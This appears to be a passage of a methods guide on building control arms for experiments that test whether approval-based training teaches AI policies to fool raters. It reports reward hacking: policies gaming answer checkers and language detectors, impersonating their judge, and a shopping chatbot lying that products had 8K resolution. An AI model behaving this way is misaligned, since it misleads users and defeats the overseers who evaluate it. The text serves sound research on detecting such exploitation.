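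Filtering can give the two arms different training questions without anyone noticing. Some training recipes skip a question when all of the policy's answers receive the same reward. The correctness arm then skips questions on which every answer is wrong, while the approval arm keeps training on them. Researchers can avoid this mismatch by fixing the list of questions before training, but an optimizer that compares answers within a group still learns nothing from a question whose answers all earn the same reward.

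Format rules are difficult because every answer checker implies one. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge, some of Wang's policies replaced "#### n" with "The answer is: n", which a strict checker would have scored 0. Kenton and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by penalizing a missing final answer under either kind of reward.

Policies can also game a rule attached to a correctness reward. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers while deliberately introducing errors into the checker. In one experiment, the checker rewarded only correct answers that were not in English. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese. An OLMo model instead inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

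The same length limit can affect the arms differently. Wang stopped every answer at 256 tokens. Late in training, the smallest judge accepted 97% of the wrong answers that had reached this limit, so the policy lost almost no reward by failing to finish. A gold reward gives credit for an unfinished answer only if the checker finds the right number in it. A limit that few answers reach avoids this difference.

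The graders can't have identical information, because a gold label contains the answer and a judge has to work it out. But the approval grader should see at least what the raters will see. The truncated stories in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment show why both the policy and the grader need the source text.

Each arm also needs several runs, because the optimizer samples different answers in each run even when the answer checker is fixed. Kenton and colleagues ran their correctness arm once and the judge-trained arm three times, and expected less variation in the correctness arm because an answer checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. But in Wang's gold-reward experiment, which also used a fixed checker, one run of the smaller policy lost 0.008 in accuracy and the other gained 0.052.

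### Differences that matching cannot remove

Even when everything on the checklist matches, a binary gold reward and a graded approval score can differ in how often they give the optimizer something to learn from, how noisy they are, how large their values are, and how much of the answer they cover.

#### Scale and density

Scale is the easiest difference to correct. If training includes a KL penalty with weight β, multiplying the reward by k has the same effect on the objective as dividing β by k:

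k · r − β · KL = k · [r − (β/k) · KL].

An arm with larger rewards can move further from the starting policy. Researchers can rescale one reward so that both have the same spread on the starting policy's answers, but the spreads will diverge as training changes the answers.

Optimizers that standardize rewards within each group of answers, as Wang's does, rescale them automatically. If four of eight answers are right, the standardized gold reward is +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. If a judge gives four answers 0.84 and the other four 0.80, the standardized rewards are also +1 and −1. The judge's slight preference then affects training as strongly as the difference between right and wrong answers. If that preference is mostly noise, rescaling amplifies the noise.

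It can't help with density, which is how often a group has any differences at all. If a policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of eight has both right and wrong answers with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸.

If each answer is correct with probability p, a group of eight contains both right and wrong answers 99% of the time when p = 0.5, but only 34% of the time when p = 0.05. The correctness arm therefore usually learns nothing from hard questions. A graded judge gives different scores to different answers even if all eight are wrong, so the approval arm learns which errors the judge scores higher. This difference is part of what makes approval training risky, so removing it completely would remove some of the effect under study.

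Thresholding the approval score makes the two rewards more alike. Kenton and colleagues sampled eight verdicts from the judge and used their average as the reward, so 6 votes out of 8 gave 0.75. A researcher could instead give 1 for at least five votes and 0 otherwise. But the approval arm would then no longer receive the reward whose effects the study set out to measure. That arm may also stop learning early. If the judge accepts 90% of answers, all eight answers in a group pass 43% of the time, and the optimizer can't learn from a group whose rewards are all equal.

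Thresholding could therefore understate exploitation. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar stall when their checker accepted answers close to the right number. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, and the policy stopped improving well below the level it reached with a clean reward.

Researchers can also make the correctness reward denser by setting it to the fraction of tests that a program passes. But a program that passes 33 of 34 tests is still wrong, and it would receive a reward of 0.97. A rater would probably struggle to find its error, so this reward could raise the correctness arm's false-positive rate for reasons unrelated to approval.

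#### Noise

An approval reward is usually wrong more often than a gold label. To check whether the amount of error matters, researchers can randomly flip some gold labels. If they reward a wrong answer with probability a and deny a right answer its reward with probability b, the average rewards are

1 − b for right answers and a for wrong answers.

If noisy labels accept a fraction a of wrong answers and reject a fraction b of right ones, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is 1 − a − b. This difference measures how much the reward still favours right answers. At the start of training, Wang's 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 35.9% of the larger policy's wrong answers at a threshold that accepted 80% of its right ones. A matching noisy label would have a = 0.359 and b = 0.20, giving a difference of 0.441, compared with 1 for clean labels.

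Egashira and colleagues found that moderate random noise slows learning but makes little difference to the final result. Consistent errors did more harm. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the policy learned to include the word and stopped improving too early. When the accepted word was "python", the policy wrote code-like text with invented results, and accuracy fell to almost zero.

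Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on either side of the right number with one that accepted them on only one side. The one-sided checker accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but led to worse performance, apparently because it pushed the policy's answers consistently too high or too low.

A noisy gold arm therefore tests only whether any equally inaccurate reward would have raised the false-positive rate. If raters accept more errors from the approval arm than from this one, the excess suggests that the particular errors favoured by the approval reward matter. The comparison requires an extra arm, and the noise slows learning. The error rates also stop matching over time, because a judge's error rate changes as the policy learns. In Wang's example, the judge's false-positive rate had risen from 35.9% to about 78% by steps 101–150.

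Giving some questions a fixed wrong gold answer would imitate a judge's persistent errors better than fresh random flips. Judging by Zhu and Kang's results, this could reduce accuracy considerably. A judge or a person also might not find an arbitrary wrong answer convincing.

#### Scope

A gold answer covers only the result, while approval often depends on the explanation too. Wang and Kenton and colleagues reduced this difference by asking the judge only whether the final answer was correct. But the judge still read the reasoning, so a policy could earn more reward by making bad reasoning look sound. Narrowing the question also makes the experiment less like ordinary RLHF, where people compare whole answers.

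Each of these remedies changes what one of the arms represents, so it is safer to keep the original approval reward and a plain gold reward as the main comparison and run a modified reward as an additional arm.

### When to stop training

Two policies can differ in accepted errors at one point in training and not at another, so researchers need a rule for choosing which versions to compare.

Stopping both arms after the same number of training steps shows what happens if developers replace one reward with the other and change nothing else. This is the simplest rule and can be fixed in advance. But the policies may learn at different speeds, so one may have changed much more than the other when training stops.

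Stopping at the same KL distance from the starting policy instead tests whether the direction of change matters when the amount is the same. The choice can affect the size of a result. In Wang's first experiments, policies fooled a small judge about 3 to 4.5 times sooner than a large one when measured in steps, but only about 2.5 times sooner in KL distance. KL distance counts all changes in the output distribution, including changes of format, so two policies can be the same distance from the starting policy even if one has learned maths and the other has learned a new way to lay out its answers.

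The correctness arm might make different errors simply because it is more capable. To address this, researchers can also compare versions of the arms with equal accuracy, which often means using an early version of the correctness arm.

Equal reward is the hardest rule to justify, because an average reward of 0.8 means strong approval from the judge in one arm and 80% correct answers in the other. Even two correctness rewards can be hard to compare. When Zhang and colleagues added tests to catch wrong fixes, the training reward on the affected tasks fell by about 13 points. But when they applied the new tests to fixes from the policy trained without them, its reward fell by almost as much, so the two policies barely differed despite the large gap in their training rewards. The rule makes more sense if it means stopping each arm when its reward levels off, which shows what each policy becomes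 once it has gained most of the reward it can.

Many studies instead report the checkpoint with the best accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this rule selected a checkpoint from steps 20–30 for the policy trained on the original tasks and from steps 60–70 for the policy trained on audited tasks. In a test for exploitation, the rule could select a checkpoint of the approval arm from before most of the damage occurred. It also uses correctness labels, which a developer relying on human approval may not have.

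The easiest protection is to save versions throughout training and choose the main comparison before looking at any ratings. Comparing policies at equal numbers of training steps is a reasonable default. Recording KL distance and accuracy for every saved version makes it possible to check the result by also comparing policies matched on those measures.

### Wang's gold-reward control

Wang's experiments show how much the stopping point and the measure of accuracy can affect a conclusion. Wang started with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 2,000 GSM8K solutions. For the control, Wang repeated the judge-training recipe with the lenient gold label as the reward, using two runs of 150 steps for each policy.

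The results for the strongest judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, look very similar to the gold results if we consider only the answers sampled during training. "Greedy" accuracy in the table comes from always choosing the most probable next word.

| Policy | Reward | Accuracy of training samples, first 10 steps → best 10 steps | Greedy accuracy on 200 held-out problems, step 0 → step 150 |
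|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 7B judge | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.33 |
| 0.5B | Gold answer | 0.23 → 0.47 | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 0.50 → 0.72 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
| 1.5B | Gold answer | 0.52 → 0.75 | 0.61 → 0.65 |

Most of the early rise in the smaller policy's accuracy on training samples was what Wang calls sampling sharpening, so it doesn't show that the policy learned much maths from the judge. Suppose a policy gives the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many different mistakes. Its greedy answer may well be right already, but a random sample is usually wrong. If training raises the probability of the right answer to 90%, the accuracy of random samples rises by 50 points while the greedy answer stays the same. On a problem where the policy's most likely answer is wrong, the same process makes that wrong answer more frequent.

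Wang checked this after 50 steps under the 3-billion-parameter judge. On problems that greedy decoding solved, the smaller policy's random samples went from 33% to 67% correct and the larger policy's from 49% to 79%. On problems it got wrong, the larger policy's samples improved only from 11.6% to 21.6%. Both gold-trained policies also showed sharpening at step 50, so sharpening is not a sign that a policy has exploited a judge.

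Sharpening leaves raters fewer occasional mistakes to catch, so the correctness arm controls for this effect only if both arms have sharpened by a similar amount. Showing raters the greedy answers as well as random samples would help check whether they have.

Wang measured the final gains from gold training on a larger set of 500 held-out problems. The larger policy gained 0.054, while the smaller policy gained 0.022, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Therefore, only the larger policy's flat accuracy under the judges can be attributed to the judges' rewards. The smaller policy's accuracy may have stayed flat because of its size, the short training or the learning rate.

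This conclusion depended on how long training ran. At step 50, the larger policy's gain from gold training was only 0.026, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.063. If Wang had stopped there, neither policy would have shown detectable learning, and the control would have given no reason to blame the judges. Longer training might also reveal a gain in the smaller policy. Wang had written down in advance what each outcome would mean and had wrongly predicted that the larger policy would show no detectable gain, so the interpretation is less likely to have been fitted to the result.

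The evidence against the judges is still weaker than it appears from the two headline numbers. Wang did not report a direct test of the difference between gold and judge rewards for the larger policy at step 150. Individual judge-trained runs gained as much as 0.085 at their peak on the 200-problem set, where the standard error is about 0.034. The intervals for the two gold-trained policies also overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish that gold training helps the larger policy more than the smaller one.

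During the gold runs, Wang kept a judge loaded and logged its scores without using them for training. Those scores could show how often the judge would have accepted the correctness arm's errors, but Wang does not report that rate.

### The verifiable-reward arm of Kenton and colleagues

Kenton and colleagues built a correctness arm at a larger scale, with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class policy and problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. In this arm, an answer checker replaced the weaker Gemini judge. The researchers compared the correctness arm with training on the judge's verdicts alone and with debate, where a second player criticizes each solution before the judge decides.

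The correctness arm reached a peak accuracy of 0.773 on held-out problems, compared with 0.726 under the judge alone and 0.747 under debate. Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between the judge's reward and the gold reward. That percentage depends on small differences in accuracy, and the 0.773 figure comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated several answers to the same question as independent, which makes their estimates look more certain than they are.

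Debate training differed from the other two methods in more than the reward. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems, while the rest trained it as a critic. The comparison between the gold reward and the judge alone is cleaner. But all three figures are peak accuracies, so they leave out the later decline under the judge.

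The gap between training reward and validation reward was much larger in the correctness arm than in the arms that used a judge, and it grew when the researchers trained on a fifth of the data. They suggest that tricks that fool the judge tend to transfer between questions better than mathematical skills do, but they say they do not yet understand the gap.

The correctness arm may have memorized answers to its training questions that it could not otherwise work out, which is a good reason to give raters only held-out questions. Its remaining errors on the training questions would be unrepresentative. Memorization also makes equal training reward an even worse stopping rule, since policies with the same score on training questions can differ in general ability.

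Kenton and colleagues report how well the judge separated right from wrong answers when it also supplied the reward, but their written results include no such figure for the correctness arm. The accuracy comparison therefore can't show how much of the rise in accepted errors would have occurred without the judge's reward. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the judge-trained policy's solutions impersonated the judge or the critic. The judge's reward is fairly clearly the cause, since ordinary maths practice is unlikely to teach this. Fluent solutions with a plausible mistake are harder to attribute. To attribute those, researchers would need to run the frozen judge on the correctness arm's answers.

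## Other control arms and what each isolates

Even when two training recipes otherwise match, replacing an approval reward with a gold answer also changes how much the policy practices explaining itself and how good it becomes at the task. The difference f_A − f_C combines the effects of all these changes.

The difference f_A − f_C also doesn't show how much each reward changed the rate at which raters accept wrong answers. In the earlier example, raters accepted 40% of the starting policy's wrong answers, 60% of the approval arm's and 52% of the correctness arm's. That 8-point difference between the two arms is consistent with different explanations, which a third arm trained on random rewards could help distinguish. If raters accept 52% of the third arm's wrong answers, training in general accounts for the whole rise in the correctness arm, and the approval reward added 8 points. If they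 accept only 40%, training in general had no effect on the rate. The correctness reward itself then raised it by 12 points, perhaps by removing the easy mistakes, and the approval reward raised it by 20.

### Random and format-only rewards

A random reward is 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of the answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared it with four other rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialized in maths. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems.

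| Reward | What earns it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The right answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the starting policy | +27.1 |
| Incorrect label | The most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required box | +13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced a gain nearly three quarters as large as the 29.1 points from ground-truth rewards. If the effects simply add up, only 7.7 points required information about which answers were right. A study with only the ground-truth arm would have attributed the whole gain to the correctness signal.

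The result depended heavily on the model. General-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one. OLMo2 models improved significantly only with ground-truth rewards, and Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random, format and incorrect-label rewards. The result also depended on the benchmark. Ground-truth rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a maths competition with questions newer than the models' training data, while the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

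#### Why random rewards can raise accuracy

Even if most of the answers that random rewards reinforce are right, that doesn't explain why random rewards help. The optimizer subtracts each group's average reward, so it penalizes the unrewarded answers, and most of those are right too. On average, the reinforcement and the penalties cancel.

Shao and colleagues suspected clipping, an optimizer safeguard that limits how much an update can change each token's probability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches the limit at 0.6, but one with a probability of 0.85 would reach it at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. Over many updates, this asymmetry can favour whatever the policy already tends to write.

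Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to 95.6%. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although individual runs could still improve by chance. In a February 2026 revision of the paper, they make clipping their main explanation and warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect better ability.

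Wu and colleagues blame contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems before. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model completed any. They then trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards produced steady improvement and random rewards produced no reliable gain. However, the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers while the random one was all or nothing, so the two arms also differed in how much detail the reward carried.

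Contamination can't fully explain the gains, though. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, report similar gains on Llama models and on QwQ, another Qwen model. They also calculate that clipping alone is too weak to teach the policy anything useful, although it makes the output more predictable. They propose instead that a strong policy loses less from random rewards because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce.

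Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that idea with two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pretraining and one from slightly later, after it had begun training on more carefully selected data. They trained both on the same stored answers to synthetic maths problems, with the same random rewards. The later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With a different set of stored answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. Both versions had the same wrong answers reinforced, so answer quality can't explain the difference. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models.

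#### What this means for a correctness arm

Accuracy can rise under a correctness reward even if the correctness information didn't cause the rise. A random-reward arm in Wen and colleagues' study would show how much of the correctness arm's improvement needed gold answers. The same concern applies to Wang's experiments, which used Qwen2.5 models. The judge-trained policies in those experiments provide some reassurance, because a general benefit of training should have raised their accuracy too, and it didn't detectably improve.

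These random-reward experiments measured accuracy, not how often people would accept the resulting errors. To estimate that, shuffled approval scores are a better random reward than a coin toss. Researchers can score a group of answers to the same question with the approval reward, then shuffle the scores among them. This keeps the spread of rewards within each group but breaks their connection with what the policy wrote.

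One run of a random-reward arm is not enough. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, the best of 16 runs took the later OLMo version from 13.5% to 80.0% using the earlier version's answers. The average gain across all 16 was 4.5 points, so the other 15 must have averaged about 0.4 points. A researcher with one run could conclude either that random rewards do nothing or that they are as good as gold answers.

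Prompts can guide training even when the rewards are random. Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a problem step by step. Random rewards still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%.

#### Separating format from correctness

A format-only arm tests whether raters accept more errors because of a tidy layout alone. It also helps interpret accuracy gains, since a policy can score higher on maths just by learning to put its answer in the right place. Wu and colleagues found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement on MATH-500 only restored the accuracy it already had without the chat template, the standard wrapper around a user's message.

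This arm stops learning once every answer has the required box, so the policy may stay much closer to its starting point than the approval arm does. This makes it a poor control for the other effects of training.

Changing the prompt often takes fewer resources than training. Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" and gained 15 points without any training. Their follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that a prompt unrelated to the task beat the default one by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined several papers of this kind and argue that reinforcement learning should at least outperform ordinary prompting. A study of rater errors can apply the same standard by showing raters some answers from the starting policy with a better prompt.

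### Length-only and style-only rewards

Approval training often makes answers longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested how much of the benefit of approval training they could reproduce by rewarding length alone in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets: WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to questions), Stack (votes on technical answers) and RLCD (conversations with synthetic preferences).

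The length-only reward was

1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. On WebGPT the target was 156 tokens, so an answer of 117 tokens earned 0.75 whatever it contained. The researchers measured success with simulated annotators from *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework in which language models stand in for people and choose between two answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each method won against the starting policy.

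| Preference data | Learned reward model | Length-only reward | Longest of 8 answers from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward model on all three datasets. Singhal and colleagues also compared answers of similar length before and after ordinary approval training. In that comparison, only 2% of the increase in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the starting answers were already close to the length limit.

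The length-only arm changed more than length. Its WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens, compared with 100 for the starting policy and 230 for ordinary approval training. The longest-of-eight answers averaged 141 tokens but won less often than the length-only arm's. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Without the penalty, the arm's win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Including the longest-of-eight comparison, which involves no training, would therefore help isolate the effect of length itself.

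The study measured preferences without checking correctness, so it can't show whether longer answers made errors harder to reject. The simulated annotators may also favour long answers more than people do, as Singhal and colleagues acknowledge.

Shao and colleagues later tested a style-only reward on a task with gold answers, rewarding the policy whenever its answer contained the word "python". Within 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote code in more than 99% of its answers, and its accuracy rose. Most other models gained little. A reward for style can therefore also change a model's ability, and with it the kinds of errors that raters see.

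To use a length-only arm in a test for exploitation, researchers could train the approval arm first and set L to the average length of its answers. If raters then accepted as many wrong answers from the length-only arm as from the approval arm, the result would help identify how the approval reward produced its effect, but it wouldn't show that the effect was harmless. Training on approval would still have caused the rise in accepted errors if the reward favoured long answers and length made errors harder to reject.

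Penalizing length in the approval arm is a less dependable test. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, it shortened the average answer from 94 to 72 tokens, but the policy won 44% of comparisons with the ordinary approval arm. The simulated annotators' bias toward longer answers could account for some of that loss.

### Better-informed raters

Raters may approve of a bad answer because they lack the information to see what is wrong with it. An informed-rater arm tests this by giving them more information while still using their judgement as the reward.

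In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of feedback for training chatbots that advise customers. In the shopping task, a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see which of three products have it, but the customer has to ask, and then buys one or leaves. For one arm, a judge compared conversations immediately after this decision. For the other, the judge first learned how the purchase had turned out, such as whether the product had the required feature. The paper calls this hindsight feedback.

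The correctness measure here is the value of the decision to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who pays $500 when a $400 product would have been suitable scores 0.8.

In simulation, training on immediate feedback steadily raised customers' satisfaction while the value of their decisions fell below zero. For example, the chatbot learned to claim that products had 8K resolution when none did. Training on hindsight feedback raised both satisfaction and value. The language model Llama-3.1-70B played the customers and the judge, so neither arm learned from human ratings.

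Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the trained chatbots, with 20 people in each of ten shopping scenarios. Half of each group used a chatbot from the immediate-feedback arm and half one from the hindsight arm. These chatbots were trained with direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

| Result | Immediate-feedback arm | Hindsight arm |
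|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots, even though one was leading them into much worse purchases. Both arms trained on a judge's preferences and differed in what the judge knew, so the study is good evidence that a policy can learn to mislead people when the judge lacks information.

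The reported p-values, such as 4 × 10⁻⁸ for the value of the decision, probably overstate the certainty. Participants in each condition of a scenario received replies from the same pre-generated set, so their results were not fully independent, and ten scenarios is a small sample of shopping decisions. However, the advantage appeared consistently across the scenarios. The published averages also don't include a false-positive rate, which here would be the share of people with an unsuitable product who were satisfied before learning the outcome.

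#### Why this arm is a closer match

An informed-rater arm can use the same kind of judgement as the approval arm, such as comparisons of whole answers. Explanations then still affect the reward, wrong answers can still receive different scores, and both policies get practice at presenting a case. Using a gold label instead usually changes all of these features of training.

A control arm trained with better-informed raters would be particularly useful for the reading task in Wen and colleagues' study, where the correctness reward ignored the policy's argument. Researchers could give the training raters the gold answer and the full passage, then ask them to judge the policy's argument as well as its choice of answer. The policy would practise arguing, but a made-up quotation would be much less likely to earn a reward. The raters who later evaluate both arms would still work without the extra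 information, because the test is whether the policies can fool people under ordinary conditions.

If the policy is trained with a reward model learned from the raters' ratings, that model also needs access to the facts that informed those ratings. Wen and colleagues' reward models lacked this access.

Giving annotators better information is also different from making their verdicts less noisy. A perfectly consistent annotator who doesn't know whether the television has 8K resolution will still reward a confident lie about it. To test the effect of inconsistency while keeping the annotators' knowledge the same, researchers can use simulated annotators like those in AlpacaFarm and train one arm on consistent verdicts and another on the same verdicts with some flipped at random.

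The informed arm can't fully replace gold answers, because a rater who knows the outcome may still prefer flattering or confident prose. Both arms can learn to exploit that preference, and subtracting one arm's false-positive rate from the other's would then miss part of the problem. Liang and colleagues' simulations included both partial and complete information about the outcome. Testing several levels of information in this way would show whether raters keep accepting fewer errors as they learn more.

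### Choosing the arms

The table lists what each contrast removes from a difference in false-positive rates. It applies when the same raters judge all the outputs in random order and training has changed the policies by similar amounts. "Training in general" covers effects such as sharpening.

| Contrast | Training in general | Format | Length | Practice at explaining | What could still explain a difference |
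|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval arm − starting policy | No | No | No | No | Any effect of training |
| Approval arm − random reward | Yes | No | No | No | Anything the approval reward favours, good or bad |
| Approval arm − format-only reward | Partly | Yes | No | No | Length, tone and content |
| Approval arm − length-only reward | Yes | No | Yes | No | Format, tone and content |
| Approval arm − correctness arm | Yes | Partly | No | No | A reward for explanations in only one arm |
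| Approval arm − informed-rater arm | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | What the ordinary raters didn't know |

None of these contrasts removes differences in ability. The informed-rater and correctness arms are both likely to solve more problems than the approval arm.

A study with a limited budget needs at least three trained policies: the approval arm, the correctness arm and an informed-rater arm. Raters should also see answers from the starting policy, preferably prompted well. If the approval arm has a higher false-positive rate than both controls, practice at explaining and training in general are unlikely to be the reason. If its rate is higher than only the correctness arm's, the difference may come from rewarding explanations at all, or from a weakness in raters that better information doesn't fix. Repeating these three arms with different random seeds is a better use of the money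 than running six arms once each.

The random-reward arm is the next one to add, and it should come first if the study also claims that correctness training improved ability. It needs no labels but does need several runs. The format and length arms can usually wait, since researchers can roughly estimate their effects by changing the starting policy's prompt or choosing its longest answers.

If there is money for only one control arm, a correctness arm with a thorough test suite is the better choice when raters judge programs by running them. When raters judge an argument, an informed-rater arm is a closer comparison because, like approval training, it rewards the policy for arguing well.

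## Measuring and testing the difference in rater errors

After training the policies, researchers need people to judge the policies' wrong answers. How they collect and count those judgments can change the false-positive rate as much as the training reward does.

### Collecting the verdicts

Raters should judge the outputs of all arms in one shuffled sequence, without knowing which policy wrote what. They should also see each question only once, since someone who has already worked out the answer will find the next attempt easier to judge. A rotation like this one meets both requirements:

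| | Questions 1–50 | Questions 51–100 | Questions 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater group 1 | Starting policy | Approval arm | Correctness arm |
| Rater group 2 | Approval arm | Correctness arm | Starting policy |
| Rater group 3 | Correctness arm | Starting policy | Approval arm |

Researchers assign raters to groups at random, and each rater sees the 150 questions in a random order. Every group judges each policy equally often, so no arm benefits from a lenient group or an easy block of questions. A fourth arm requires a fourth group and block. Wen and colleagues instead assigned questions to raters at random, which gives the same balance on average, but chance imbalances can remain with as few as 10 programming raters.

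Raters should have the same time limit for every output, so that a long answer leaves less time to check each sentence, as it would in ordinary use. Logging the time they spend shows how often they run out. Raters also need to do the work themselves, or the study may measure a chatbot's errors instead of theirs. Wen and colleagues disabled copying in their programming interface to stop raters from pasting programs into ChatGPT, and during the training round they dropped people whose verdicts read like a chatbot's.

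Pay should reward both accurate verdicts and honest confidence. Wen and colleagues paid reading raters $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, which rewards accuracy but gives no reason to report the exact degree of doubt. A quadratic scoring rule rewards both. Let p be the rater's stated confidence that an output is correct, and let y be 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The rule could be

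payment in dollars = 4 × [1 − (p − y)²].

A rater who thinks the chance is 50% earns $3 by saying so and an average of $2 by claiming certainty. A rater who thinks the chance is 75% earns an average of $3.25 by saying so and $3 by answering either 50% or 100%. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) used this kind of rule to score probability judgements about medical images in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*.

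### Counting "unsure" verdicts

Suppose raters judge 100 wrong answers from each arm. They accept 65 from the approval arm, reject 30 and mark 5 as unsure. From the correctness arm they accept 47, reject 23 and mark 30 as unsure. The difference between the arms depends heavily on what happens to the unsure verdicts:

| Treatment of "unsure" | Approval arm | Correctness arm | Difference (points) |
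|---|---|---|---|
| Count as rejection | 65% | 47% | +18 |
| Leave out | 68.4% | 67.1% | +1.3 |
| Count as half an acceptance | 67.5% | 62% | +5.5 |
| Count as acceptance | 70% | 77% | −7 |

Counting unsure answers as rejections, as Wen and colleagues did, makes sense if a doubtful output would get a second check before anyone relied on it. Leaving them out removes 30 answers from one arm and only 5 from the other, so the remaining answers are no longer comparable. It is more dependable to make raters choose between accepting and rejecting, then ask how confident they are. The forced choice gives the main false-positive rate, and the confidence ratings show how many choices were close to guesses.

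### Acceptance of right answers

A rater can reduce its false-positive rate to zero by rejecting everything, so a low rate alone doesn't show that the rater is accurate. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes five kinds of remedy for model judges that overlook omissions in AI-written clinical notes, including different prompts, more votes and an automatic prompt optimizer. Each remedy changed the balance between false positives and false negatives, but none made the judges usefully better at telling a complete note from an incomplete one.

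Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates these two kinds of change. If t is the share of right answers that raters accept and f the false-positive rate, then

sensitivity = z(t) − z(f)
criterion = −½ · [z(t) + z(f)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity measures how well raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The criterion measures how much convincing they need, and a lower value means they are more lenient.

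Suppose raters accept 65% of the approval arm's wrong answers and 47% of the correctness arm's. If they accept 90% of right answers from both arms, their sensitivity is 0.90 for the approval arm and 1.36 for the correctness arm, so they are worse at recognizing the approval arm's errors. But if they accept 90% of the approval arm's right answers and only 79% of the correctness arm's, their sensitivity is about the same for both (0.90 and 0.88). In that case, they are more willing to accept any answer from the approval arm, right or wrong, which could be due to smoother prose alone.

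### When raters meet few errors

People miss things more often when those things are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, such as looking for a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which miss rates rose from 10% to 30–40% when targets became rarer and nothing else changed. A rater's targets are errors, so a miss means approving something wrong, which is a false positive.

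The correctness arm usually makes fewer errors than the approval arm. If raters judged its outputs in a separate batch, they might become lenient because so many of the answers were right. That would raise f_C and hide part of the difference between the arms. If Wen and colleagues had these outputs judged separately, their result could understate the difference.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 40–60% of trials to one with targets in 1–30%. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare, with a standardized shift in criterion of 1.80 (95% interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their sensitivity did not change detectably. The true shift in criterion is probably somewhat smaller than this average, because small studies tended to report larger shifts.

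Feedback after every trial enlarged the shift. Without feedback, the effect can disappear or reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe categorization experiments in which people began to count borderline cases as members of a category once clear members became rare. Similarly, a rater who rarely sees clearly wrong answers might start to reject right answers over trivial flaws. Since raters in studies like Wen and colleagues' typically get no feedback on their main verdicts, the visual-search average is a poor guide to how far their criterion would move.

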